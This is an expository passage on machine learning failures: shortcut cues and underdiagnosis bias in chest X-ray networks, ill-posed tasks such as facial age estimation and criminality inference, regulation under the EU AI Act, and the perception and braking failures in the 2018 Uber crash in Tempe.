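Damaging the images did not show which cue the networks used either. They did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and scored 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy ones. Performance stayed high when a filter removed everything except fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole.

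A cue found throughout the image could come from the body or from the equipment and its settings. Gichoya and colleagues thought the equipment and settings were an unlikely source, because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race, and because in two of the collections all patients went through the same process, "presumably independently of race". But one machine can take several views at several settings, and staff may choose different ones for different patients.

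In a 2024 article in Nature Communications, William Lotter argued that such choices do matter. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe his work as showing that technical recording parameters, such as the view, contribute substantially to the recognition of race. Lotter also concluded that mitigating these factors reduces the underdiagnosis bias. This fits a finding from *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether race could be read from the grey levels of an image without its structure. Sutariya and Petersen report that a count of the grey levels was enough. The grey levels of an X-ray depend on the patient's body, but also on the exposure and on how software processed the image.

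The invented hospital shows how the view could produce a racial gap. Among ill patients with a doubtful shadow, its network detects those who had a portable X-ray and misses those who went to the department. Suppose that 60 per cent of the white patients in this group had a portable X-ray, but only 40 per cent of the Black patients did. The network then misses 40 per cent of the white patients in the group and 60 per cent of the Black patients, even though race has no effect on any score. If the view is the whole explanation, the gap will disappear when researchers compare only portable images. A gap caused by doctors' missed diagnoses would remain.

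### Describing the difference in words

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to make such hidden cues explicit by describing in words how two large groups of X-rays differ. The system draws 20 images from each group, writes a caption for each image and uses a language model to propose differences. A second network measures how well each proposed difference fits every image, and the system ranks the proposals by the gap between the two groups' averages. It repeats the process with the best proposals and zooms in on the relevant regions. On 57 pairs of groups whose real difference radiologists had checked, the top-ranked answer scored 47 per cent, against 2 per cent for a general-purpose predecessor.

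Shen and colleagues trained a network on 15,000 X-rays to classify patients as white, Asian or Black. They then gave RadDiff the images that the network had most confidently labelled white or Asian. The descriptions of the white group mentioned implanted ports and the position of breathing tubes. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian group described normal lungs, compared with none for the white group. Shen and colleagues conclude that such networks recognise race largely through non-biological factors, and compare the result to the bias Lotter described.

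The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Ports and breathing tubes are signs of illness and treatment, so the two groups may have differed in how sick they were. Shen and colleagues did not balance the training images by disease. Gichoya and colleagues had also found that diagnoses alone predict race poorly. RadDiff works through captions, so it can report only what a caption would mention, which rarely includes a slight shift in grey levels. It is useful for finding a tube or a marker, but poorly suited to the kind of diffuse cue that Gichoya and colleagues were looking for.

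### Rival explanations for the gap

Acquisition is one of several possible causes of unequal underdiagnosis. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the design of the 2021 study made it impossible to tell these causes apart.

Their first alternative explanation is that the groups differ in age and in how common disease is. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 9 per cent of Black women over 40 and 21 per cent of those under 40, so the odds of a clear X-ray were about 2.7 times as high for the younger women. If a network can estimate age from the image, it is statistically justified for it to give young women correspondingly higher "no finding" scores. With one threshold for all patients, more ill young women then get a false all-clear, and fewer healthy ones get a false alarm. Seyyed-Kalantari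 and colleagues had read this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, but it is consistent with both explanations.

The second alternative concerns the labels. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so their labels may contain the same errors. Suppose a group contains 100 ill patients and doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A network that copies the doctors will match every test label and appear unbiased, while one that correctly detects disease in all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms. We can read the measured gap as underdiagnosis only if we assume that the test labels are right. But the training labels came from the same pool, so they should then be right too, and the networks could not have learned the bias from them. Bernhardt and colleagues add that the labelling software was unreliable. Its F1 score, which combines missed and spurious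 labels into one figure with a maximum of 1, was as low as 0.76 for "no finding" in the Stanford data when compared with radiologists.

Patient selection is another difficulty, and the original study contains some of the evidence for it. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying, and the test set contained few people over 80. In the Boston data, the hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lacked this information. If Black and white patients reach intensive care at different stages of illness, the patients being compared differ in more than race.

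Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, alongside the first, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both in one reply. Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, reports that in this reply they accepted several points about differences in disease prevalence, training on biased data and the labelling software, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such networks. In the original article they had also argued that a higher underdiagnosis rate disadvantages a group even when lower prevalence explains it. That is a reasonable answer about harm, but it doesn't settle the dispute about causes, which matters because different causes need different repairs. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that developers can correct for differences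 in age or prevalence by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds, whereas wrong labels require experts to relabel the images.

Later studies have tested some of these explanations separately. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) drew test sets from the Stanford data so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. They compared an ordinary disease network with classifiers built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. With the foundation model, performance in detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8 to 7.8 per cent lower for women. The ordinary network had much smaller gaps. This agrees with Sutariya and Petersen, who report that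 gaps in ordinary chest X-ray networks tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and disease. Differences between the patients may therefore account for much of the 2021 result, but they do not explain the foundation model's gaps.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a network that learned from X-rays paired with their reports, on 666 Stanford images that radiologists had labelled directly. Overall, CheXzero was about as accurate as three other radiologists or more accurate, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on three findings, but its underdiagnosis gaps by sex, age and race were larger than theirs. Errors by report-reading software in the test labels cannot explain the larger gaps, but doctors' omissions in the reports CheXzero learned from still could. The sample was also small.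 Black patients make up about 5 per cent of the whole Stanford collection, so in the same proportion the test set would contain only about 36 images of them, and only those showing the disease count towards the rate of missed cases.

No single explanation fits all these results. The gaps are well documented, but it is uncertain how much of them comes from acquisition and whether networks cause them by using race as a cue.

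### Does a network use what it can recognise?

A network can be trained to recognise race from an image, but one trained to detect disease may ignore that information. To find out how much of it a disease network retains, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier to predict race from the list of numbers that the network computes for each image. Sutariya and Petersen did this with a disease network trained on the Boston data and obtained an AUC of 0.64 for race, compared with the 0.97 that Gichoya and colleagues obtained by training a network for race itself. Sutariya and Petersen's precautions, such as using only frontal views, may have lowered their figure.

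Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, applied the same technique to a large set of disease networks trained with different methods and settings. The more information about age, race or sex a network retained, the larger its gap in missed disease between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs. They conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlations support this but don't prove it, because a training setting could increase both the retained information and the gap, as could a view or an exposure that differs from group to group.

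### Removing the trace

Developers can try to remove a shortcut from the images before training. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, sheared them, shrank them and applied a fisheye distortion. A network trained on the distorted images retained less demographic information, and the gaps in its error rate narrowed by about 5 per cent between racial groups, 14 per cent between age groups and 22 per cent between the sexes.

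Sutariya and Petersen compared three simpler treatments. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them, cropping trims the image to a rectangle around the lungs, and the third treatment evens out local contrast. They trained on Boston images and also tested on Stanford images. All figures are AUCs, and a lower AUC for race is better.

| Treatment | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
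|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Masking removed the most racial information at Stanford but made the network clearly worse at detecting disease there. Cropping barely reduced detection performance, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it as a simple way to reduce the risk of bias. However, the benefit was small and limited to Stanford, where the average difference between racial groups in disease detection fell from 0.078 to 0.068. In Boston it rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. Cropping removes markers at the edge of an image but not the effects of the view or the exposure, which alter the picture of the lungs themselves.

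Other methods change the training instead. In experiments by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the rate at which ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods that penalise a network for retaining group information, or that give extra weight to the group with the worst results, closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But the improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. For five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, networks with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger ones elsewhere. For three more, the correlation between the gaps was positive but weak. The networks that were fairest at other hospitals were often those that had retained the least demographic information.

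MIT reports that Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, therefore advises hospitals with enough data to train networks on their own images. This avoids the mismatch between hospitals, but it leaves the portable-machine shortcut in place, because it works well inside a single hospital. The shortcut will fail there too once the hospital buys more portable machines and starts using them for patients who are less ill.

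## Ill-posed problem statements: questions the data cannot answer

Using a brighter lamp to reduce sensor noise, or cropping an X-ray to remove some traces of the equipment, doesn't help if the network's input doesn't contain enough information to answer the question developers have set. The idea of an ill-posed problem goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who asked in the early 1900s which equations of physics made sensible problems. He considered a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes little when the data change a little. The equation x² = −1 fails the first condition because it has no solution among the real numbers, and x + y = 10 fails the second because it has infinitely many. Sharpening a blurred photograph fails the third, because the blur has almost erased the fine detail and a little grain can lead to a very different sharp picture.

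The conditions of existence, uniqueness and stability need some adjustment for classification. A network always returns a label, so existence has to mean that there is a fact for the label to match. Uniqueness means that the input has only one correct label. Stability can't hold everywhere, since any threshold turns a tiny change in some scores into a change of label, so the concern is how many inputs lie that close to the threshold.

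### What can be wrong with a question

Suppose that 100 people look the same in their photographs, as far as any network could tell, and 60 of them are adults. The best possible answer is "adult" for all of them, and it is wrong for 40. More generally, if p(x) is the share of adults among people whose image is x, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is the average over all images of

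min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Irreducible error arises when the same input is consistent with more than one answer. Additional information, such as a passport, would remove it, but a larger network given the same input would not. This error is also hard to measure, because an actual network's error rate gives only an upper limit on it.

Sometimes the data determine the answer to a different question from the one being asked. A police force may want to know where burglaries will happen, but its records show where officers found or heard about them. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they will record more crime there, and a network could predict the records perfectly and still mislead the force. Social scientists say such a measure lacks construct validity, meaning it does not capture the concept it stands for. Hadamard's conditions do not detect this defect, because the question about records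 can have exactly one stable answer.

A target may also not be a real property, as with a "criminal face", and then the existence condition fails. More informative inputs can fix the age question and better records might fix the burglary question, but neither would help here.

### Age checks at a limit of 18

Age is a real property with a definite value, which makes facial age checks a good case for studying irreducible error on its own. Suppose that software estimates a person's age from a photograph, that its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and that anyone with an estimate of 18 or more passes. Using the normal probability Φ as before, the share of people aged exactly 17 who pass is

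1 − Φ((18 − 17) / 2.5) = 1 − Φ(0.4) = 34 per cent

and the share of people aged exactly 20 who fail is

Φ((18 − 20) / 2.5) = Φ(−0.8) = 21 per cent

The operator can raise the cut-off, with these results:

| Exact age | Pass at 18 (%) | Pass at 20 (%) | Pass at 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 0.8 | under 0.01 |
| 17 | 34 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 79 | 50 | 2 |
| 25 | 99.7 | 98 | 50 |
| 30 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 98 |

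A cut-off of 25 stops almost every 17-year-old, but it also rejects about 98 per cent of 20-year-olds, who are legally adults. Shops can accept this because rejected customers can show an identity card, which gives their date of birth. The higher cut-off sends doubtful cases to this check without making the face a better guide to age.

### Results from NIST

The assumed error can be compared with test results. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by NIST, the US standards institute, on about eleven million photographs from visa offices, immigration offices, border crossings and police stations. An update of August 2025 covers 33 algorithms. On good photographs from immigration offices, with a cut-off age of 25, the best algorithm passed 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 52 per cent.

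In the worked example, fewer than 0.3 per cent would pass even on the day before they turned 18. One reason for the difference is that real errors are larger. The example's standard deviation of 2.5 years corresponds to a mean absolute error (the average size of the miss) of about 2.0 years, while the best algorithm's was 2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24. Its false positive rate is also an average over groups, and a group whose ages it overestimates can contribute most of the false positives. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the mean error does not show how many estimates are far too high, which is what matters in this kind of check. At the same cut-off, the best algorithm turned away 14 per cent of adults, with every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally.

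The next table gives the percentage of 17-year-olds who passed at 25, by sex and region of birth, for five of the algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Regula 000 | 7 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
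| Yoti 003 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Dermalog 001 | 13 | 14 | 31 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39 | 24 | 12 | 76 | 36 | 6 |

Some of these figures are based on few people (the 3 per cent for Idemia has a margin of error of 2 points either way), but the large gaps are well beyond what chance would explain. Girls usually passed more often than boys, but Neurotechnology's algorithm passed boys more often among both East Africans and East Asians, and Dermalog's did worst on Eastern European girls. All five algorithms were given the same photographs, so the weaker ones must have missed usable information. Much of the error must therefore be reducible, even if a face does not determine an age.

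Newer algorithms support this. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 a later Dermalog algorithm had the lowest false positive rate at a cut-off of 25, at 1.7 per cent, and that demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest entries. In February, according to Biometric Update, an algorithm from ROC had the lowest mean errors so far for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. The size of the irreducible error is unknown.

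The age estimates are unstable too. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in much the same pose. A perfect estimate would rise by 1/365 of a year each day. The steadiest algorithm's estimates changed by an average of 0.95 years from one day to the next, and the least steady algorithm's changed by 3.1 years. The likely causes were clothes, hair, room lighting and sensor noise. Estimates also varied during a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, even while he sat almost still. Most algorithms consistently overestimated Kalina's age by several years, an error that averaging many pictures would not remove.

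### Age estimation at the border and online

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use such software on asylum seekers who say they are children and have no documents. Its guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), schedules testing throughout 2026 and use at the border in 2027. At present, officers treat a person of doubtful age as an adult only if two of them independently judge that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. The software would give them an additional estimate, but they would still decide. The guide puts the top systems' error at about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, takes this to be a mean absolute error. If so, the standard deviation would be about 3.1 years, and the software would estimate 37 per cent of people aged exactly 17 to be 18 or over, even if it had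 no tendency to overestimate.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office report of April 2025 on seven age-estimation algorithms. The best supplier's system estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18, and its average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years. Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for an algorithm from Cognitec, the German company that the Home Office has chosen. With a cut-off of 18, the algorithm classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in office photographs and more than two thirds in webcam pictures taken at borders. The border pictures are probably closer to those that officers take of new arrivals.

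The internal report also says that trauma and hard travel seem to age people's faces, at least temporarily. About 500 people in the tests had been photographed on arrival, and the Home Office could not tell whether their age estimates were poor because of their condition or because of the quality of the pictures. Better cameras may not solve this problem, because if exhaustion makes a 16-year-old look 20, a sharp photograph will also show a face that looks 20.

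Raising the cut-off can increase the ratio between two groups' error rates while shrinking the difference. Lighthouse Reports found that at a cut-off of 18, West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as Eastern European ones to be classed as adults by the Cognitec algorithm. At 24, they were more than ten times as likely. This can happen without any change in the software if the age estimates follow a bell curve. Suppose that the estimates for two groups of 16-year-olds average 18.3 and 16.2 years, each with a standard deviation of 2.5. At a cut-off of 18, 55 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second count as adults. At 24, 1.1 and 0.09 per cent do. The ratio rises from about 2 to 12, while the difference falls from 31 percentage points to one. The higher cut-off therefore misclassifies far fewer children in both groups, but nearly all of those it still misclassifies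 are in the first group.

Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the government to scrap the plan. But officers working without software also make serious mistakes. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an official inspection of 100 initial decisions. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and 22 of them turned out to be children. Cases that reach a local authority are probably the more doubtful ones, so this is not the officers' general error rate. Still, it suggests that it is hard to tell from face and manner alone whether someone is a child. The NIST tests can't provide the relevant comparison, which is between officers' decisions with and without a software estimate on the same arrivals.

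Online age checks usually let users prove their age in another way. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act allow errors on up to 15 per cent of 17-year-olds but only 1 per cent of children aged 8 to 13. The looser limit for 17-year-olds reflects the greater difficulty of judging ages close to 18. Meta has agreed in a legal settlement to specific goals for the share of minors whom its checks identify as over 18, according to Fortune (2026). When the company launched AI age checks for teenagers, it published no error rates and no breakdown by group, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*.

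### Impossible tasks

Age can be estimated from data, though with large errors. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that some deployed systems attempt tasks at which no system could succeed. They started from a database of more than 800 incidents, kept the 283 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted these by kind of failure. Their first category is "impossible tasks", followed by faults in engineering, deployment and communication. They object that people debating AI ethics tend to assume that a product works and then ask whether it is fair.

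Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible if the observable data has no plausible connection to the target, and their main example is inferring criminality from a person's appearance. A task is practically impossible if the necessary data cannot be obtained. They put predictive policing in this second category because accurate data about when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist". Victims don't report every crime, and police find more crime where they look for it. Whether a task is practically impossible can also depend on the setting. American health records are fragmented and designed for billing, and IBM's attempt to support cancer treatment ended up using invented patients instead of real ones, which led to unsafe recommendations.

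The argument about policing seems too strong as a general claim. Owners report most car thefts because insurers require it, but many victims of sexual assault never go to the police. Police records are therefore a tolerable substitute for data on some crimes and a very poor one for others, so the verdict should depend on the crime. Raji and colleagues concede that claims of impossibility can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice without further evidence of failure.

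Their category also includes emotion recognition, which has a different defect. Anger is real, so a correct label exists, but a face does not determine it. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Developers often train these networks on labels from annotators who looked at the same pictures. A network may then learn quite accurately which faces people *call* angry, which is a well-posed question, but an employer who buys the product wants to know how the worker feels.

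### Criminality and the authors' reply

In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained four classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, nearly half of whom had criminal convictions. In the best-known result, a neural network flagged 89 per cent of the convicted men and 7 per cent of the others. They presented this as support for inferring criminality from faces, and critics compared the work to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features.

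Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, answered that they opposed any practical use of the method, and showed by a calculation how badly it would perform. They took China's crime rate, 0.36 per cent, as the share of men who are offenders. Of 100,000 men, 360 would then be offenders, and the network would flag 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the other 99,640. The chance that a flagged man is an offender is therefore

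320 / (320 + 6,975) = 4.39 per cent

The calculation is correct, and it shows that a flagged man does not have a nine-in-ten chance of being a criminal. But it relies on the assumption that the 89 per cent figure measures something about criminals, which the critics disputed.

In their reply, Wu and Zhang call it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. They had no data on social class, and they suspect that accuracy would fall if they could control for it. The convicted men's pictures were government identity photographs, while most of the others came from organisations such as law firms and estate agents, which had taken them for their websites. A network could have learned to recognise company portraits, which is the kind of shortcut that misled the X-ray networks.

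Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face, so that the classifiers could not use white collars as a clue, and tried to rule out differences between cameras. They also assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and found that none of the classifiers could then do better than chance. This is fair evidence that the networks had not simply memorised a small dataset, but it is not evidence against a shortcut, because random labels break the link between the label and the source of the photograph as thoroughly as any link between the label and the man's character. Critics had also noticed what looked like faint smiles on the non-criminal faces. The Chinese students and colleagues whom Wu and Zhang consulted saw no smiles but found those faces more relaxed, and the study had not controlled for that.

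Wu and Zhang say that they only wanted to know whether a machine could learn people's first impressions of strangers. Answering that question requires labels that record those impressions, but their labels came from court records.

### Whether above-chance accuracy proves the task valid

Accuracy reliably above chance on new photographs of faces shows a statistical association between the images and the labels in that collection. It does not show that the task is possible, because the images may be associated with the label without being associated with the property that the label is supposed to record.

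Suppose there are two equally common types of face, unrelated to behaviour, and 10 per cent of the men with each type have committed a crime. Courts never convict an innocent man, but they convict 60 per cent of offenders with the first type of face and 30 per cent of those with the second, perhaps because witnesses and judges find the first type more threatening. Two thirds of convicted men then have the first type of face, compared with just under half of the rest. On a test set with equal numbers of convicted and unconvicted men, a classifier that labels every face of the first type "criminal" is right 59 per cent of the time. It does better than chance only because the courts are biased, and adding photographs would make the result more certain without removing that bias.

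A stronger test would take its labels from a source that does not depend on how people look, and its photographs from a single setting. The criminality study met neither condition. Age estimation comes close to meeting both, because birth dates are recorded independently of appearance and NIST compares people photographed in the same offices. Faces also change with age for obvious biological reasons.

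Research on sexual orientation shows that a question can be ill-posed even when the trait being predicted is real. Unlike a criminal nature, sexual orientation is a trait people can report about themselves. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then at Stanford University, reported in 2018 that a classifier given one dating-site photograph each of a gay and a heterosexual man could tell which was which 81 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time for women. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that much of the signal could come from make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle. Wang and Kosinski had acknowledged that grooming played a part, and said they published to warn of a threat to privacy. That threat exists whichever side is right about the cause, since a government that persecutes gay people might use a classifier that relies on grooming. But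 if the classifier did rely on grooming, its accuracy would not show that facial structure reveals orientation, and might not carry over from dating profiles to passport photographs.

### The EU AI Act and American proposals

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits several of these uses. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The preamble gives doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition as one reason. The Act also bans systems that categorise individuals by biometric data to infer traits such as sexual orientation, and systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime.

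The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. A shop may still use it on customers under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, although a customer's face is no more informative than an employee's. Lawmakers were also concerned about the power employers and schools have over the people they watch, which explains the distinction but does not make the remaining uses valid. The Act does not ban age estimation outright, and it does not bind the UK. Jha argues that the Home Office keeps its software outside most rules for high-risk AI by describing it as merely assistive, even though the first decision on age determines whether a person enters the asylum system as a child or as an adult.

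The United States has no comparable federal law. A 2023 Senate bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, would have stopped federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without specific permission from Congress, but it did not become law. Its definition of facial recognition included inferring emotion from a face. Raji and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers could cover many such products. The commission can act against deceptive claims without proving intent to deceive, and advertising a function that no product could perform is misleading. This would help a company that had bought a worthless emotion detector, but it is less clear how much it would help the job applicants the company had already rejected.

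## How a wrong label becomes an accident

A safety failure occurs when a system's output leads to physical injury, damage or a serious risk of either. Most misclassifications don't cause one. For example, a car that mistakes a bus for a lorry still brakes for it. The danger depends on which classes the network confuses, how long the error lasts and how the rest of the system responds. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, including the brakes and the driver, and a network's error rate is a poor guide to it.

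### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The carmakers' standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies its vocabulary to neural networks. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what a component can do, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that activates it. Together they produce an output insufficiency, such as a wrong or missing label, which may make the vehicle behave dangerously. In the dusk example, the functional insufficiency is the network's poor performance on dark clothing in dim light, and the triggering condition is the woman in the dark coat stepping into the road.

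Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was absent from the network's training data. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another sign that requires a stop, the label is wrong but the car still stops.

Risk can be defined as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity. Standard training accounts only for exposure, because it counts errors on all examples equally unless engineers add weights. A network can therefore become more accurate overall by learning to distinguish buses from lorries, even if it becomes slightly worse at detecting children.

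### Ordinary errors and hardware faults

In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues estimated how many wrong labels would matter to a self-driving car. They sorted the labels of ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into two groups. The first contained people, vehicles, large animals and other large objects. The second contained labels such as household objects and small animals. They counted an error as safety-critical if the network confused different kinds of thing within the first group, such as a boy and a car, or gave something in the first group a label from the second, such as labelling a boy as a flower. They did not count mistaking a boy for a girl, or a flower for a boy.

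Laskar and colleagues then compared ordinary errors with errors caused by transient hardware faults, which are momentary faults in a chip, such as when a high-energy particle strikes it and turns a stored 0 into a 1. To imitate these faults, they flipped one random bit in the output of a random layer while the network was processing an image. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the flips left the label unchanged. When the label changed, the error was safety-critical 26 per cent of the time on ImageNet, compared with less than 10 per cent for ordinary errors. On CIFAR-100 the figures were about 37 and 20 per cent. In an ordinary error, the network usually chooses the label of a similar object, but a flipped bit can make a number in the calculation vastly larger, and some networks then labelled a man as a mushroom or a baby as a snail.

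Laskar and colleagues conclude that safety-critical systems probably need protection against hardware faults. But their percentages measure what share of errors are safety-critical, not how often errors happen. Their ResNet-50 network mislabelled about 25 per cent of ImageNet pictures. If 6 per cent of those errors were safety-critical, roughly the average in the study, that makes about 1.5 per 100 pictures. Only 1.7 per cent of the injected faults changed this network's label, and if 26 per cent of those changes were safety-critical, that makes about 0.4 per 100 faults. Even if a fault occurred during every picture, ordinary inaccuracy would therefore cause more than three times as many safety-critical errors as faults would, and real faults are rare.

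The low share of dangerous ordinary errors may not carry over to the road either. About 70 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures showed things in the second group, where by definition no error could be safety-critical, but most of what a car needs to detect belongs to the first group. The study also treats a false positive as harmless caution, although a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a boy who isn't there may be hit from behind. It tests single pictures, so it can't show what happens when a label keeps changing.

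### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) under the control of Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

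The car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it recorded no sensor failure. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
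| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
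| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software used each label to predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. It could also use the object's earlier positions, but it discarded these whenever the label changed. The woman's earlier positions would have shown her moving across the road, but after each change of label the software treated her as an object that had just appeared.

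A steadier label might not have been enough to prevent the crash. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", and for most of that time the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The label was not clearly wrong, because she was pushing a bicycle and none of the system's categories (vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other") neatly fits a person doing that. The danger came from the assumption that a bicycle follows its lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk, but only if it labelled her a pedestrian continuously, and it never gave her that label at all.

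### The second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for gentle braking to prevent the crash. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator received no alert when this delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

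The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when failures are rare. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, and its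 supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras inside the cars.

### What would have prevented the crash

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB calculated that the woman would have been in such a driver's normal field of view from 3.9 seconds before impact, and that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her.

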